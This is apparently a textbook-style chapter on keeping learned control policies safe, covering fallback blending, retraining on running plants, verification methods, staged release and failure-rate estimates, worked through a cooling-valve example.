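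Here d(x) is the squared, scaled distance from the operating point where the system should settle. The linear controller has weight 1 at the operating point, 0.25 at a distance of one unit and 0.04 at two units. The slope of r is zero at the operating point, so the blend has the same action and gains there as the linear controller. If the linear controller is stable near that point, the blend is too.

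In a simulated pendulum, the blend of a linear controller and a learned policy took 26 steps to settle after a push, the same as the linear controller alone. Two learned policies without the linear controller took 29 and 49 steps on average. But the blend does the reverse of an out-of-distribution fallback, because it gives the learned policy almost full control in the states farthest from the operating point. That is reasonable if engineers understand the plant well only near that point, but it gives no protection in states that training did not cover.

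Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, give the safe controller more weight in unfamiliar states. Their method, RL-AR, applies

a = β(s)a_safe + (1 − β(s))a_learned.

The safe action comes from a controller that plans several steps ahead with an approximate plant model. The weight β starts close to 1 in every state. Training then adjusts it towards the blend with the highest estimated reward, mostly in states the system visits often. Tian and colleagues report that the method stayed safe during training in simulations, even when parameters of the approximate model were wrong by more than 60%.

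They also prove that the blend's expected total reward differs from the safe controller's by at most a constant times (1 − β)Δa, where Δa is the difference between the two actions. The bound is very weak because the constant is proportional to the number of possible states. For the valve's 40,401 distinguishable states, with a discount factor of 0.99 and all other quantities set to 1, the constant is about 400 million, while the difference in total reward can't exceed 200. The bound also covers only reward, not violations of limits. β is the output of a neural network, and nothing guarantees that it stays close to 1 in states far from the training data.

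Like interpolation, blending can combine two good actions into a bad one, or two stable controllers into an unstable one. The safety argument for Simplex doesn't cover blending, because it assumes the certified controller has full control after the switch.

Blending the learned and fallback actions is safe if the plant is linear, the recoverable set is convex, and each action alone would keep the next state in that set. Every blend then keeps the next state in the set too, by the same argument as for vertex control. Otherwise, the monitor has to check the blended action itself. A design can blend the actions to avoid jumps while the state is far from the edge of the recoverable set, but it should give the fallback full control before the state reaches the edge.

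## Retraining the policy while the system is running

Once a fallback controller is controlling the plant, the operators may want to retrain the policy for the new conditions. Retraining is rarely fast enough to deal with the emergency that prompted it. Suppose the cooling process is 10 °C below its trip limit, the temperature at which a protection system shuts it down, and is warming by 2 °C a minute. If nothing intervenes, it will reach the limit in 5 minutes. If retraining takes 20 minutes, another controller has to keep the process below the limit for the whole run.

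Learning from the plant itself takes much longer. If each control step lasts ten seconds, 20 minutes of operation give only 120 measurements. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues note in *XQCfD* (2026) that many algorithms that combine expert demonstrations with trial and error need millions of steps to match a policy trained only to copy the expert. At ten seconds each, a million steps take about 116 days.

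### Four ways to change the controller

| Change | Data it needs | What it can damage | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a trained state to the table | A good action for that state, from a model or from measurements | The actions in every adjoining cell | Delete the entry |
| Update the policy on the live plant | Many steps, including trials of unproven actions, and a measure of success | The plant, and any part of the policy | Reload the old policy, though harm to the plant remains |
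| Retrain in a simulator, then deploy | A simulator that matches the plant as it is now | Nothing until deployment, then any region the simulator gets wrong | Reload the old policy |
| Add an online correction to a frozen policy | A measured error at every step | Every action, up to the limit on the correction | Set the correction to zero |

Retraining requires a measure of success, which is easy to overlook. Jin and Zhang (2026) point out in *Agentic-VLA* that a robot in use has no true reward signal, and that learned estimates of its progress are noisy enough to mislead training. The valve controller can compute a reward from the temperature at every step. But if the real aim is product quality, which a laboratory reports hours later, the controller cannot tell which valve openings were responsible for the result.

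### What one new table entry changes

Adding an entry looks like the most limited of the four changes, but its effect spreads. Suppose engineers add a temperature level at 70 °C to the valve table. At 20 kW they keep the interpolated opening of 25%, and at 40 kW they raise it from 55% to 65%. Multilinear interpolation then gives these openings:

| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C, 40 kW | 55% | 65% |
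| 70 °C, 30 kW | 40% | 45% |
| 65 °C, 30 kW | 30% | 32.5% |
| 75 °C, 25 kW | 41.25% | 42.5% |

The change at each state is 10 points times the weight of the new entry. It averages 2.5 points over the two adjoining cells and is zero only on their outer edges. In a larger grid, an interior entry belongs to four cells if there are two state variables and to 256 if there are eight.

The new entry also changes how strongly the valve reacts to temperature. At 40 kW, the opening used to rise by 2.5 percentage points per degree across the temperature range. It now rises by 3.5 points per degree below 70 °C and 1.5 above. An entry above 80% would have made the valve close as the process warmed from 70 °C to 80 °C.

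With inverse-distance weights, a new entry changes the action almost everywhere. Adding the 65% opening to the original four moves the opening at 70 °C and 25 kW from 33.3% to 38.6%, compared with 32.5% to 35% under the multilinear rule. Multilinear weights are easier to maintain because engineers know which cells to test again. For the linear valve plant, the proof that the temperature stays between 60 °C and 80 °C requires two more corner checks. Both pass on a clean exchanger, where the next temperatures from the new corners are 70.25 °C and 68.25 °C.

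### How retraining goes wrong

Learning on the live plant requires *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. Suppose the process is at 73 °C and 40 kW with the valve at 30%, and its temperature limit is 85 °C. The temperature peaks at 83 °C if the valve stays at 30% for one step before the fallback opens it, but at 87.25 °C if the learner tries 25% for that step. Because a single experiment can take the process out of its recoverable set, every exploratory action has to pass the same recovery check as an ordinary one.

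The plant data also contain less information than the same number of independent readings would, because successive readings are correlated. If each reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, 120 readings give an estimate of the average about as precise as six independent ones would. Feedback reduces the information further. The valve opens whenever the process warms, so the records don't show what a smaller opening would have done at the same temperature.

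A simulator avoids both problems, but engineers usually retrain because the plant has stopped behaving like its model. If the exchanger has fouled and the simulator still models a clean one, retraining reproduces the old policy. Engineers first have to fit the simulator to recent measurements, which may come from a faulty sensor. At 70 °C and 30 kW with the valve at 40%, the prediction error of 1.2 °C could come from fouling, or equally from a sensor that reads 30 kW when the true load is 36 kW.

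Testing the valve at a second opening distinguishes fouling from a faulty sensor. At 60%, the fouled process would cool by 1.2 °C per step, and the process with the faulty sensor by 1.8 °C. Without this test, engineers may train the policy to compensate for a faulty sensor that a technician will later replace.

Retraining can also erase what the policy already did well. Palenicek and colleagues explain how this happens within the first updates of a standard algorithm. The algorithm improves the policy according to a critic, and if the critic starts with random values, it gives a good policy no credit for being good. Training then pulls the policy towards whatever the random critic happens to rate highly. Their remedy is to train the critic on the demonstrations first and then to maximise

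E[Q(s, a)] − α D(π ‖ π₀),

where Q is the critic's score, π₀ is the original policy, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's choice of actions departs from the original's. They also design the network so that π₀ chooses almost at random in states far from the demonstrations, which leaves training free to explore there. That suits a simulated robot hand. On a plant, unfamiliar states are where random actions do the most harm.

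A table with local weights doesn't forget in this way, because distant entries keep their values during an update. In a neural network, the same parameters affect the action in many states, so an update at one state can also change the action at others. Any earlier proof about the network no longer applies after the update. The safety proof for HorizontalCAS, one of the simplified aircraft systems, took 227 hours of processor time, so a network that changed every minute would never have a valid proof.

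### What happened to adaptive control

Control engineers faced these problems long before they used neural networks. An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own gains during operation. One of the first to fly was the Honeywell MH-96 in the third X-15, an American rocket plane that climbed from dense air almost into space. Control surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the gains must be high there, but the same gains make the aircraft oscillate in dense air. The MH-96 raised its gains until the control surfaces began a small, steady oscillation, then kept the gains near that level. It worked on dozens of flights.

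On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew the aircraft to 266,000 ft. An electrical disturbance during the climb had degraded the control system and added to his workload. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about Mach 5 on the way down. Adams recovered from the spin at about 118,000 ft, but the aircraft was upside down in a steep dive. The adaptive system then began a sustained pitching oscillation, which prevented it from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up, and Adams died.

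NASA's accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, with the electrical disturbance as a contributing factor. The adaptive controller therefore did not start the accident, but it prevented recovery. It set its gain based on an oscillation, and after the spin that oscillation no longer indicated what the designers had assumed.

Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the weakness was general among the adaptive algorithms of the time. In their example, the designer believes the plant is 2/(s + 1), a first-order lag. The real plant has an additional factor of 229/(s² + 30s + 229), whose response dies out about fifteen times faster and seems safe to ignore. With ordinary feedback, the first-order model is stable at any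 positive gain, but the real plant becomes unstable when the gain exceeds about 17.

A fixed gain of 5 would be safe on both. But the adaptive algorithms can raise the gain without limit, either when the reference signal oscillates at certain frequencies or when a disturbance of any frequency affects the measured output. In a simplified case, suppose the gain grows at a rate equal to the squared error, and a sensor disturbance of 0.5 sin(ωt) always remains in the error. The average squared error is 0.125, so a gain that starts at 1 reaches 17 after 128 units of time, and the system appears to work normally for most of that time.

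Common remedies are to stop adapting while the error is small, limit the gains, and let them decay slowly towards their original values. Each requires the designer to decide in advance how much the controller may change.

### Repairing a policy from the fallback's interventions

When a fallback overrides the learned policy, it supplies a safe action for a state where the policy lacked one. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses these interventions as training data. Before each step, its safety controller simulates the policy several steps ahead. If the simulated run breaks a limit, a solver checks whether any later actions could keep the system safe if the policy's proposed action is taken. If the solver finds none, the controller substitutes another action.

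The simplest version of the repair works much like DAgger, with the safety controller as the expert, and ends when the safety controller no longer intervenes. The drawback is that the policy also learns the safety controller's caution. For a policy that was optimal to begin with, Zhou and colleagues prove that interventions over H steps add a cost of at most

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2,

where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run, and each step costs at most 1. With 100 steps and three interventions in 2% of runs, the last term alone is 99, which is almost the highest cost possible. The bound therefore permits serious losses without showing that they occur.

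The improved version starts from the naively repaired policy. It adjusts the recorded runs so that their actions are as close to the original policy's as the safety limits allow, and then trains on the adjusted runs. In a simulated task, a car had to reach a hilltop at no more than a set speed. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but exceeded that speed on arrival. The naive repair took 89.3 steps and the improved one 84.9, without any interventions.

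Zhou and colleagues ran a driving test that is closer to the problem of a changed plant. They trained a policy on recordings of manual driving at 8 m/s, then put a frictionless patch in a simulated roundabout. If the car left its lane, it had to return within 5 seconds.

| Controller | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no ice | 8.0 m/s | 7.1 m/s | 0.27 m |
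| Original policy | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m |
| Original policy with safety controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m |
| Naive repair | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Improved repair | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m |

Under the original policy, the car skidded out of its lane on the ice and kept driving outside it. Both repaired policies brought the car back without help. When the researchers removed the ice, the car with the naively repaired policy still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary, while the car with the improved policy stayed in its lane. A valve policy retrained for a fouled exchanger could fail in the same way after someone cleans the exchanger, so engineers have to test a repaired policy under the original plant conditions as well as the new ones.

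The repair depends on a safety controller with a usable model of the plant. An approximate model of the car was enough here, but the solver took 0.39 seconds on average, while the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds. At 8 m/s, a real car would travel about 3 metres before the solver finished. The repair ends when a set of sampled runs, ten in the driving test, needs no intervention, which is evidence of safety but not proof.

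### Keeping an earlier guarantee during retraining

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, work out in advance how far a policy's parameters can change before a safety property might fail. They first list the states in which at least one action is unsafe. They then compute the largest box of parameter values they can around the current ones in which every policy provably chooses a safe action in all of those states. Retraining for a new task can use any standard gradient method, but the program clips the parameters back into the box after each update.

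To prove something about a box of policies, the program calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and its input is 10, the product lies between 19 and 21. The program carries these ranges through every layer of the network. They widen with each layer, so in a deep network the box for which the proof succeeds can be very small.

The proof also needs a test for whether the most probable action is safe. If a state has M safe actions, it is enough that their probabilities add up to more than M/(1 + M), because the most probable safe action then has a probability above 1/(1 + M), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. This test is stricter than necessary, so the method rejects some acceptable policies. With two safe actions and one unsafe one, for example, the threshold is two thirds. A policy that gives the safe actions probabilities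 of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe action 0.40 fails the test, even though its most probable action is safe.

The researchers tested it in Frozen Lake, a small grid in which a simulated walker must reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained a policy on one arrangement of holes, retrained it on another, and then returned it to the first. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Retraining method | Critical states with a safe choice, old lake | Safe episodes, old lake | Goal reached, old lake | Goal reached, new lake |
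|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Penalty on changing important parameters | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Clipping to the safe box | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The penalty, a standard method called elastic weight consolidation, preserved the right choice in 94% of the critical states, yet 40% of episodes were unsafe. A few wrong choices can make many episodes unsafe if they lie on the route the policy takes. In a second grid world, every method kept all episodes safe, although only clipping kept a safe choice in every critical state. On larger lakes, clipping somewhat reduced success in the new task.

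The guarantee assumes a finite list of states and actions, a policy that already passes the test, and at least one safe action in every critical state. More importantly, it covers only the old task, so Anisimov and colleagues don't guarantee that the walker avoids the new holes as well as the old ones. For the valve, the equivalent would be a policy that provably remains safe on a clean exchanger while it runs on a fouled one.

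Engineers can use a stronger version for the linear valve plant. For each trained state, they can calculate every valve opening that keeps the next temperature between 60 °C and 80 °C, both with a clean exchanger and with cooling reduced by up to a fifth. For instance, at 80 °C and 40 kW, the fouled exchanger removes 0.6 kW per percentage point of opening, so the valve must be at least 66.7% open to stop the temperature from rising.

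| Trained state | Present opening | Openings that keep the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C, 20 kW | 10% | 0–26.6% |
| 80 °C, 20 kW | 40% | 33.4–100% |
| 60 °C, 40 kW | 30% | 0–53.3% |
| 80 °C, 40 kW | 80% | 66.7–100% |

A learning algorithm can change all four entries at once, and the proof still holds as long as each entry stays in its interval. The proof still assumes a valve that moves instantly and a load between 20 kW and 40 kW. Keeping the entries in their intervals ensures that the temperature stays within its limits, but the policy can still be wasteful.

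### Alternating between verification and training

The safe box works only if the policy is already safe. *VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) starts from policies that fail verification and uses the failures to improve them. The policies are decision trees, which divide the state space into boxes and use one action in each. Like the VerticalCAS check, the verifier calculates step by step which states the system could reach, and it may include some that the system can't, so a failure may be a false alarm. At each step, it splits the reachable regions along the tree's boundaries and applies the tree's action for each piece. If every region stays within the safe states, this proves the policy safe for the number of steps checked.

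When a region leaves the safe states, it is usually too late to learn anything there. The program therefore traces the failure back through the earlier actions, by ten steps in one of the tests, to states from which a better policy might still avoid it. Half of the new training runs start in those states, and half start in the usual ones so that the policy does not get worse there. The verifier then checks the candidate policy, and the program discards it if it does worse than the current one.

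The researchers compared this with the same cycle, except that all training runs started from the usual states. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright. In MountainCar, a weak car has to reach a hilltop within 200 steps.

| Result | Before | Usual starts only | Half from traced failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average steps proven safe, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
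| MountainCar: runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |

Much of the improvement therefore comes from replacing the current policy only when the new one is verified to be better. The traced failures mainly speed up training. On CartPole, the average reached 85.1 proven steps after two rounds of training with them and after ten rounds without them.

The verifier did not prove any CartPole policy safe for all 200 steps, and it ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs. The average reward, which counts up to 500 steps, also fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suggest that the reward fell because training runs ended at step 200. An engineer who adopts the method should therefore set a minimum for ordinary performance as well as for safety.

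The tests also show that a high average reward is weak evidence that a retrained policy is ready for release. Six CartPole policies had nearly perfect average rewards, but none passed verification for 200 steps. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure.

Each verification took a median of 180 seconds for CartPole and 23 seconds for MountainCar on powerful graphics processors, and each round of training used 100,000 simulated steps. That is fast enough for overnight maintenance but too slow for an emergency. The proof also applies to a known model of the plant, so if the model describes a clean exchanger, the cycle can certify a policy that would overheat the fouled one. An interpolated table would also need a modified verifier, because its action varies within each cell.

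### Adding a small correction to a frozen policy

An online correction is the only one of the four changes that can act within seconds. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, leave the trained policy untouched and add a learned term to its action:

applied action = policy's action + gain × correction.

Before deployment, one method records how the joints of a healthy simulated robot move. During operation, a correction learns from the difference between the recorded and actual movements. A supervisor raises the gain when the average reward stays well below its best level and otherwise lets it decay to zero. The design uses remedies from adaptive control: learning stops while errors are small, the correction has a fixed maximum, and its fast-learning part decays.

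The researchers introduced faults only after training and ran each condition 30 times. The table gives the average total reward for a moderate fault of each type, without and with the correction.

| Simulated robot | Weaker motors | More joint damping | More ground friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,612 → 7,239 | 5,093 → 7,502 | 11,958 → 19,517 |
| Ant | 4,542 → 5,622 | 3,816 → 4,728 | 3,796 → 4,551 |
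| Humanoid | 8,168 → 13,981 | 10,108 → 15,282 | 11,099 → 19,825 |

The correction raised the average in all nine cases, but individual runs varied widely. For the Ant with more friction, the improvement is small enough that it could be due to chance. The paper's summary gives a gain of up to 66% for HalfCheetah, but the averages for weaker motors imply a gain of 100%. A rival policy, which had trained on these types of fault and estimated the current fault, did better on HalfCheetah with weaker motors and with more damping. On the Humanoid, the rival did worse than the frozen policy under all three faults.

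Under some severe faults, the Ant and Humanoid did worse with the correction than with the frozen policy alone. Jayasinghe and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of stability, and they tested only in simulation. Limiting the size of the correction doesn't guarantee stability, because a small action at the wrong moment can still amplify an oscillation.

For the valve, the limit also determines which faults the correction can handle. Suppose the correction may add or subtract up to 10 percentage points. At 30 kW, that is just enough to hold the process at 70 °C when fouling reduces cooling by a fifth. When fouling reduces cooling by half, 10 points is not enough. At 80 °C, the correction raises the policy's 60% to 70%, and the process still warms by 0.75 °C per step, compared with 1.5 °C without the correction. The slower warming gives the fallback more time.

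The intervals calculated for the valve table also determine which corrections are safe. A correction can open the valve by up to 16.6 percentage points more before the 10% entry leaves its interval. It can close the valve by at most 6.6 points, because the 40% entry must stay above 33.4%. Under the same assumptions as before, any learned correction within these limits keeps the temperature between 60 °C and 80 °C.

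A correction that stays large for weeks indicates that the policy no longer fits the plant. When this happens, Jayasinghe and colleagues train a fixed adapter offline from the slowly learned part of the correction, so that the online part can return to zero and correct for the next fault. The adapter is a new policy component and needs the same checks as any other change.

### A release procedure

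The following procedure treats every retrained policy as a new version of the controller.

1. Hold the plant with the fallback controller. Save the current policy together with its test results, its detector threshold and the plant model behind its proofs.

2. Collect measurements at several loads and openings, all within the recoverable set, and compare each important sensor with an independent one. Then look for the cause. If the exchanger is dirty, cleaning it may be better than teaching the policy to live with it.

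3. Train offline. Fit the simulator to one part of the new measurements and test its predictions on the rest. Include states from normal operation in the training, as the VESPA researchers did, so that the policy still works after a repair.

4. Verify the new version. For a table, this means checking every cell that touches a changed entry, including the states between its corners. For a neural network, it means repeating the whole proof. Recalculate the recoverable set for the plant as it is now, and calibrate the detector again. Discard the candidate if it does worse than the old version on any safety test, even if its average reward is higher. The new version also cannot simply inherit the old one's operating record as evidence of its reliability.

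5. Run a trial without authority. The new policy receives live measurements and calculates openings, but the fallback still controls the valve. This reveals wrong units, missing signals, sudden jumps and commands outside the limits. It cannot reveal how errors accumulate, because the policy's actions don't affect the next state.

6. Deploy the new version in stages. Start with moderate loads, far from the temperature limit and with an operator present, and extend the range only after each stage meets criteria set in advance. Keep the monitor and the fallback active throughout, and stop all online learning apart from corrections within proven limits.

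7. Roll back if the prediction errors, the fallback rate or the share of limited actions exceeds its threshold. Return control to the fallback first, because the old policy may be unsafe on the changed plant. Reload the old version only if its assumptions hold again, for instance after someone has cleaned the exchanger. Reloading the software does not cool the process, so the rollback has to begin while the state is still in the recoverable set.

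## Estimating how reliable the whole system is

A policy that passes every release test can still fail in operation, and so can its detector and its fallback. To estimate how often the whole system breaks a limit, engineers combine the rate of dangerous situations with the chance that each layer of protection fails. They need test evidence for these numbers, and each retraining makes some of that evidence obsolete.

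### A failure calculation for the valve

The rates in this example are invented, and a failure means that the process exceeds its 85 °C limit. The system leaves the trained region once every 100 hours on average. The detector misses 5% of these departures, and a fifth of the missed departures lead to a failure. When the detector catches a departure, the fallback fails 1% of the time.

| Path to failure | Calculation | Failures per hour |
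|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the departure and the policy breaks the limit | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.000100 |
| The detector catches the departure but the fallback fails | 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.01 | 0.000095 |
| Total | | 0.000195 |

The total is about one failure in 5,100 hours, or 1.7 a year in continuous operation. In general, with departure rate λ, miss rate m, share q of misses that break a limit, and fallback failure rate f, the failure rate is

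λ[mq + (1 − m)f].

The next table shows what each improvement would achieve on its own.

| Change | Failures per hour | Hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000195 | 5,100 |
| Half as many departures | 0.0000975 | 10,300 |
| Half the miss rate | 0.0001475 | 6,800 |
| Half the share of misses that break the limit | 0.000145 | 6,900 |
| Half the fallback failure rate | 0.0001475 | 6,800 |
| A perfect detector | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

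Halving the number of departures helps most, slightly more than a perfect detector would, because both paths to failure begin with a departure. Training at more states around the region can do this if the policy performs well in the added area. Otherwise the same failures happen inside the region, where the detector is less likely to raise an alarm.

Lowering the detector's threshold can also cause failures, because it adds false alarms that make the fallback take over unnecessarily. Halving the miss rate prevents 0.0000475 failures an hour. If each unnecessary takeover has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, one extra false alarm every 21 hours cancels that gain.

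### Failures inside the trained region

The calculation so far leaves out failures that begin inside the trained region, where the plant spends nearly all its time. If these occur 0.0001 times an hour, the total failure rate rises to 0.000295 an hour, or one failure in about 3,400 hours. Halving the number of departures from the trained region would then reduce the total by only a third.

For a controller that acts every ten seconds, a rate of 0.0001 an hour allows one failure in 3.6 million steps. Exhaustive checks like the one for ACAS X can find bad states inside the region, but they give a share of states rather than a rate. To convert that share into a rate, engineers need to know how often the plant reaches each bad state and how often the monitor intervenes there.

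Fouling of the heat exchanger belongs in this part of the calculation if the trained region is defined only by temperature and heat load. It also needs its own fallback failure rate, because the average of 1% would be far too low. With cooling reduced by half and a load of 40 kW, a fallback that only moves the valve fails every time.

### Why the policy and the detector may fail together

The 20% in the calculation must be the share of *missed* departures that break the limit. Engineers may instead run the policy without a detector and measure the share of all departures that break the limit. The two shares are equal only if the detector's misses are unrelated to the policy's mistakes. In the worst case, the detector misses only departures where the policy breaks the limit, and the total triples to 0.000595 failures an hour, or one in about 1,700 hours.

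This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats several protections at once. A policy and detector built from the same data are prone to it. Suppose the process liquid boils at 72 °C but the simulator doesn't model boiling. The policy then learns poor openings above 72 °C, and a detector calibrated on the simulated states gives those same states a low score. A detector that compares predicted with measured temperatures is more likely to catch the problem, because it also uses measurements from the real process.

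Shared sensors have a similar effect. If the thermometer sticks at 70 °C while the load is 30 kW and the valve is at 40%, the model predicts a constant temperature, and the reading matches it exactly. Fouling could then warm the process, and neither the policy, the detector nor a fallback that uses the same thermometer would respond.

Hodge and colleagues describe using separate datasets for training and verification, and having independent testers verify the model before deployment. Both safeguards help guard against a model that fits its training data too closely. But if both datasets come from the same simulator, they share its errors, so at least some of the verification data should come from the plant.

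Adding a second detector helps less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests. If two detectors each miss 5% of departures independently, only 0.25% get past both. Reliability engineers often correct such figures with a *beta factor*, the share of failures that affect both devices at once. With a beta factor of 10%, about 0.7% of departures get past both detectors, nearly three times as many.

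### What retraining adds

Suppose every departure that the detector catches leads to a policy update, and 2% of updates damage the policy at a state it previously handled well. The detector catches 9.5 departures in 1,000 hours, so in that time there will be 0.19 damaging updates on average, with a 17% chance of at least one. The damage persists until someone finds it, and it is hard to detect in operation because the affected state still has familiar coordinates.

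The increase in the failure rate depends on how long the damage lasts. Suppose the damage from each update stays hidden for 2,000 hours on average and adds 0.0002 failures an hour during that time. On average, 0.38 damaging updates are then present at any moment, and they add 0.000076 failures an hour, which raises the original total by 39%.

To be worthwhile, the updates have to prevent more failures than they cause. If they help only by making departures rarer, they must reduce the departure rate by more than 28%, from 0.01 to below 0.0072 an hour. This figure takes into account that fewer departures also lead to fewer updates. If engineers find the damage within 200 hours on average, a reduction of about 4% is enough. Testing each update over the whole trained region before release can therefore matter as much as making the updates better.

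### How much evidence a failure-free test gives

If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which is

λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

A test of 10,000 failure-free hours supports an upper bound of about 0.0003 failures an hour at the 95% confidence level. A system with the calculated rate of 0.000195 would have a 14% chance of completing the same test without a failure. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.000195 at the same confidence level takes about 15,400 failure-free hours, or 21 months, and any failure during the test increases the hours required.

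| Failures in 10,000 hours | 95% upper bound, failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00030 |
| 1 | 0.00047 |
| 2 | 0.00063 |
| 3 | 0.00078 |

The test conditions also have to match operating conditions. Ten plants that each run for 1,000 hours provide 10,000 hours in total, but none runs long enough to test the effect of fouling that takes 5,000 hours to develop.

Testing each part separately is faster. To show with 95% confidence that the fallback fails less than 1% of the time, engineers need 299 successful takeovers in a row. These would take more than 31,000 hours to occur naturally, but 299 deliberate tests of ten minutes each take about 50 hours. The tests have to resemble real departures, including those that are inconvenient to test.

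Test hours count only for the version of the policy that produced them. If the policy is updated after every caught departure, each version runs for only about 105 hours on average. Even if a version runs for 105 hours without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 0.028 an hour, or about one failure every 35 hours. A policy updated this often never accumulates strong evidence of this kind, however long the plant runs.

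Some evidence can still apply after the policy is updated. Tests of an unchanged fallback remain useful if they started from states that the new policy can also reach. For an interpolated table with local weights, engineers can show that the actions in most cells are the same as before. But the changed actions in other cells may send the plant into the unchanged cells more often or from a different direction, so the old operating hours are only partial evidence of the new policy's reliability.

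Operating records can reveal a wrong assumption long before a failure occurs. At an assumed rate of 0.01 departures an hour, the engineers expect ten in 1,000 hours, and the chance of 20 or more is about 0.3%. If they count 20, they should revise the departure rate and the failure estimate. The revision belongs in the *safety case*, which Hodge and colleagues describe as a document that combines the evidence with a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Its owners have to maintain it throughout the system's life.

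### Where to test

Random starting states near normal operation mostly repeat what training has already covered. The tests in this table look for specific weaknesses.

| Place or condition | Example for the valve | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a cell | 70 °C and 30 kW | The plant behaves differently between trained states |
| Edge of the trained region | 79.5 °C and 80.5 °C | The detector responds late or the command jumps |
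| Moment of switching | 78 °C and 40 kW, with the valve at 30% | The fallback takes over too late |
| Model error | Cooling 20% weaker than in the simulator | A safety margin exists only in simulation |
| Fault | A frozen thermometer or a stuck valve | Several protections depend on the same part |

A grid of four variables with ten levels each has 6,561 cell centres, too many to test on a plant. Engineers can run them all in simulation and repeat the worst cases on the equipment.

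The switching test needs precise timing. Starting from 78 °C with a clean exchanger, the fallback keeps the peak at 84.5 °C if it takes over immediately. A delay of one step raises the peak to 88 °C, three degrees above the limit. A test that starts the fallback by hand would miss a delay in the detector, so the test has to include everything from the sensor to the valve.

### Tests on a simulated reactor cooling system

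*Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues) tests a learned policy under several of these conditions. The simulation represents a submarine reactor that has lost its coolant pump, so only density differences between hot and cold liquid drive the flow. The cooling loop has two legs, each with a heat exchanger and four heaters that stand in for the reactor's power. The policy switches the heaters on and off. It has to keep as many on as possible without exceeding a temperature limit, even when the submarine tilts and changes the flow.

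To make the policy robust, the researchers trained it with temperature errors of 1 K, chosen to make the right action as uncertain as possible. When they tested it with errors of 4 K, it still kept the temperature below the limit after an initial transient. With still larger errors it exceeded the limit, although its reward fell more slowly than that of a policy trained without errors. Testing with increasingly large errors is more informative than testing only at the training level, because it shows roughly how large the errors can get before the policy fails.

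In another run, the system was tilted by 35 degrees and the capacity of a heat exchanger was later reduced. The policy responded to both changes by switching off more heaters. This shows that it can compensate for this kind of heat exchanger fault, but one run with one fault gives little evidence of how often it would succeed.

Montana and colleagues also mapped the policy's actions across the temperatures of the two legs. Where one leg was much hotter than the other, the policy turned on all the heaters. They consider this arguably harmless because the modelled physics prevents such large differences. But a failed thermometer could falsely indicate such a difference to the policy, so engineers should test physically impossible readings as well as possible ones.

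To make the policy easier to inspect, the researchers trained a decision tree to imitate it. The tree matched up to 97% of the policy's actions using only the two current temperatures, while the policy also receives earlier temperatures and the tilt angle. The tree is useful for finding odd behaviour, but verifying it would not verify the policy, because the actions it fails to match could include the dangerous ones.

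### A comparison between simulation and a real plant

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that controlled real equipment, the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has a boiler, a heat store and two units that generate both heat and electricity. The table compares the policy with the conventional rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three real ones.

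| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature | 1.1 K | 0.9 K | 1.1 K | 3.5 K |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The learned policy did better on all three measures in simulation but worse on all three on the plant, where its temperature shortfall was almost four times as large as in simulation. The exact differences are uncertain because the real runs had different starting conditions and the test lasted only three days.

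The engineers had calibrated the simulator with plant data, and over a two-day validation its total electricity and gas use differed from the measurements by 6% and 5%. But several calibrated parameters reached the edges of their permitted ranges, which suggests errors in the model or the measurements. The rule-based controller had the same shortfall in simulation and on the plant, so a check with that controller alone would have made the simulator look accurate. The learned policy operated the plant differently, for instance by frequently switching the heat store between charging and discharging. Engineers therefore have to validate a simulator under the actions of the policy they intend to deploy.

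Lademann and colleagues report that the policy ran stably on the plant. Even if no failure occurred in the 72 hours it ran, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about one a day. The plant also had a fallback, which restored the rule-based controller when the temperature in the middle of a storage tank left its permitted range (45 °C to 85 °C during production). This fallback can't prevent the violation because it starts only after the temperature has left the range.

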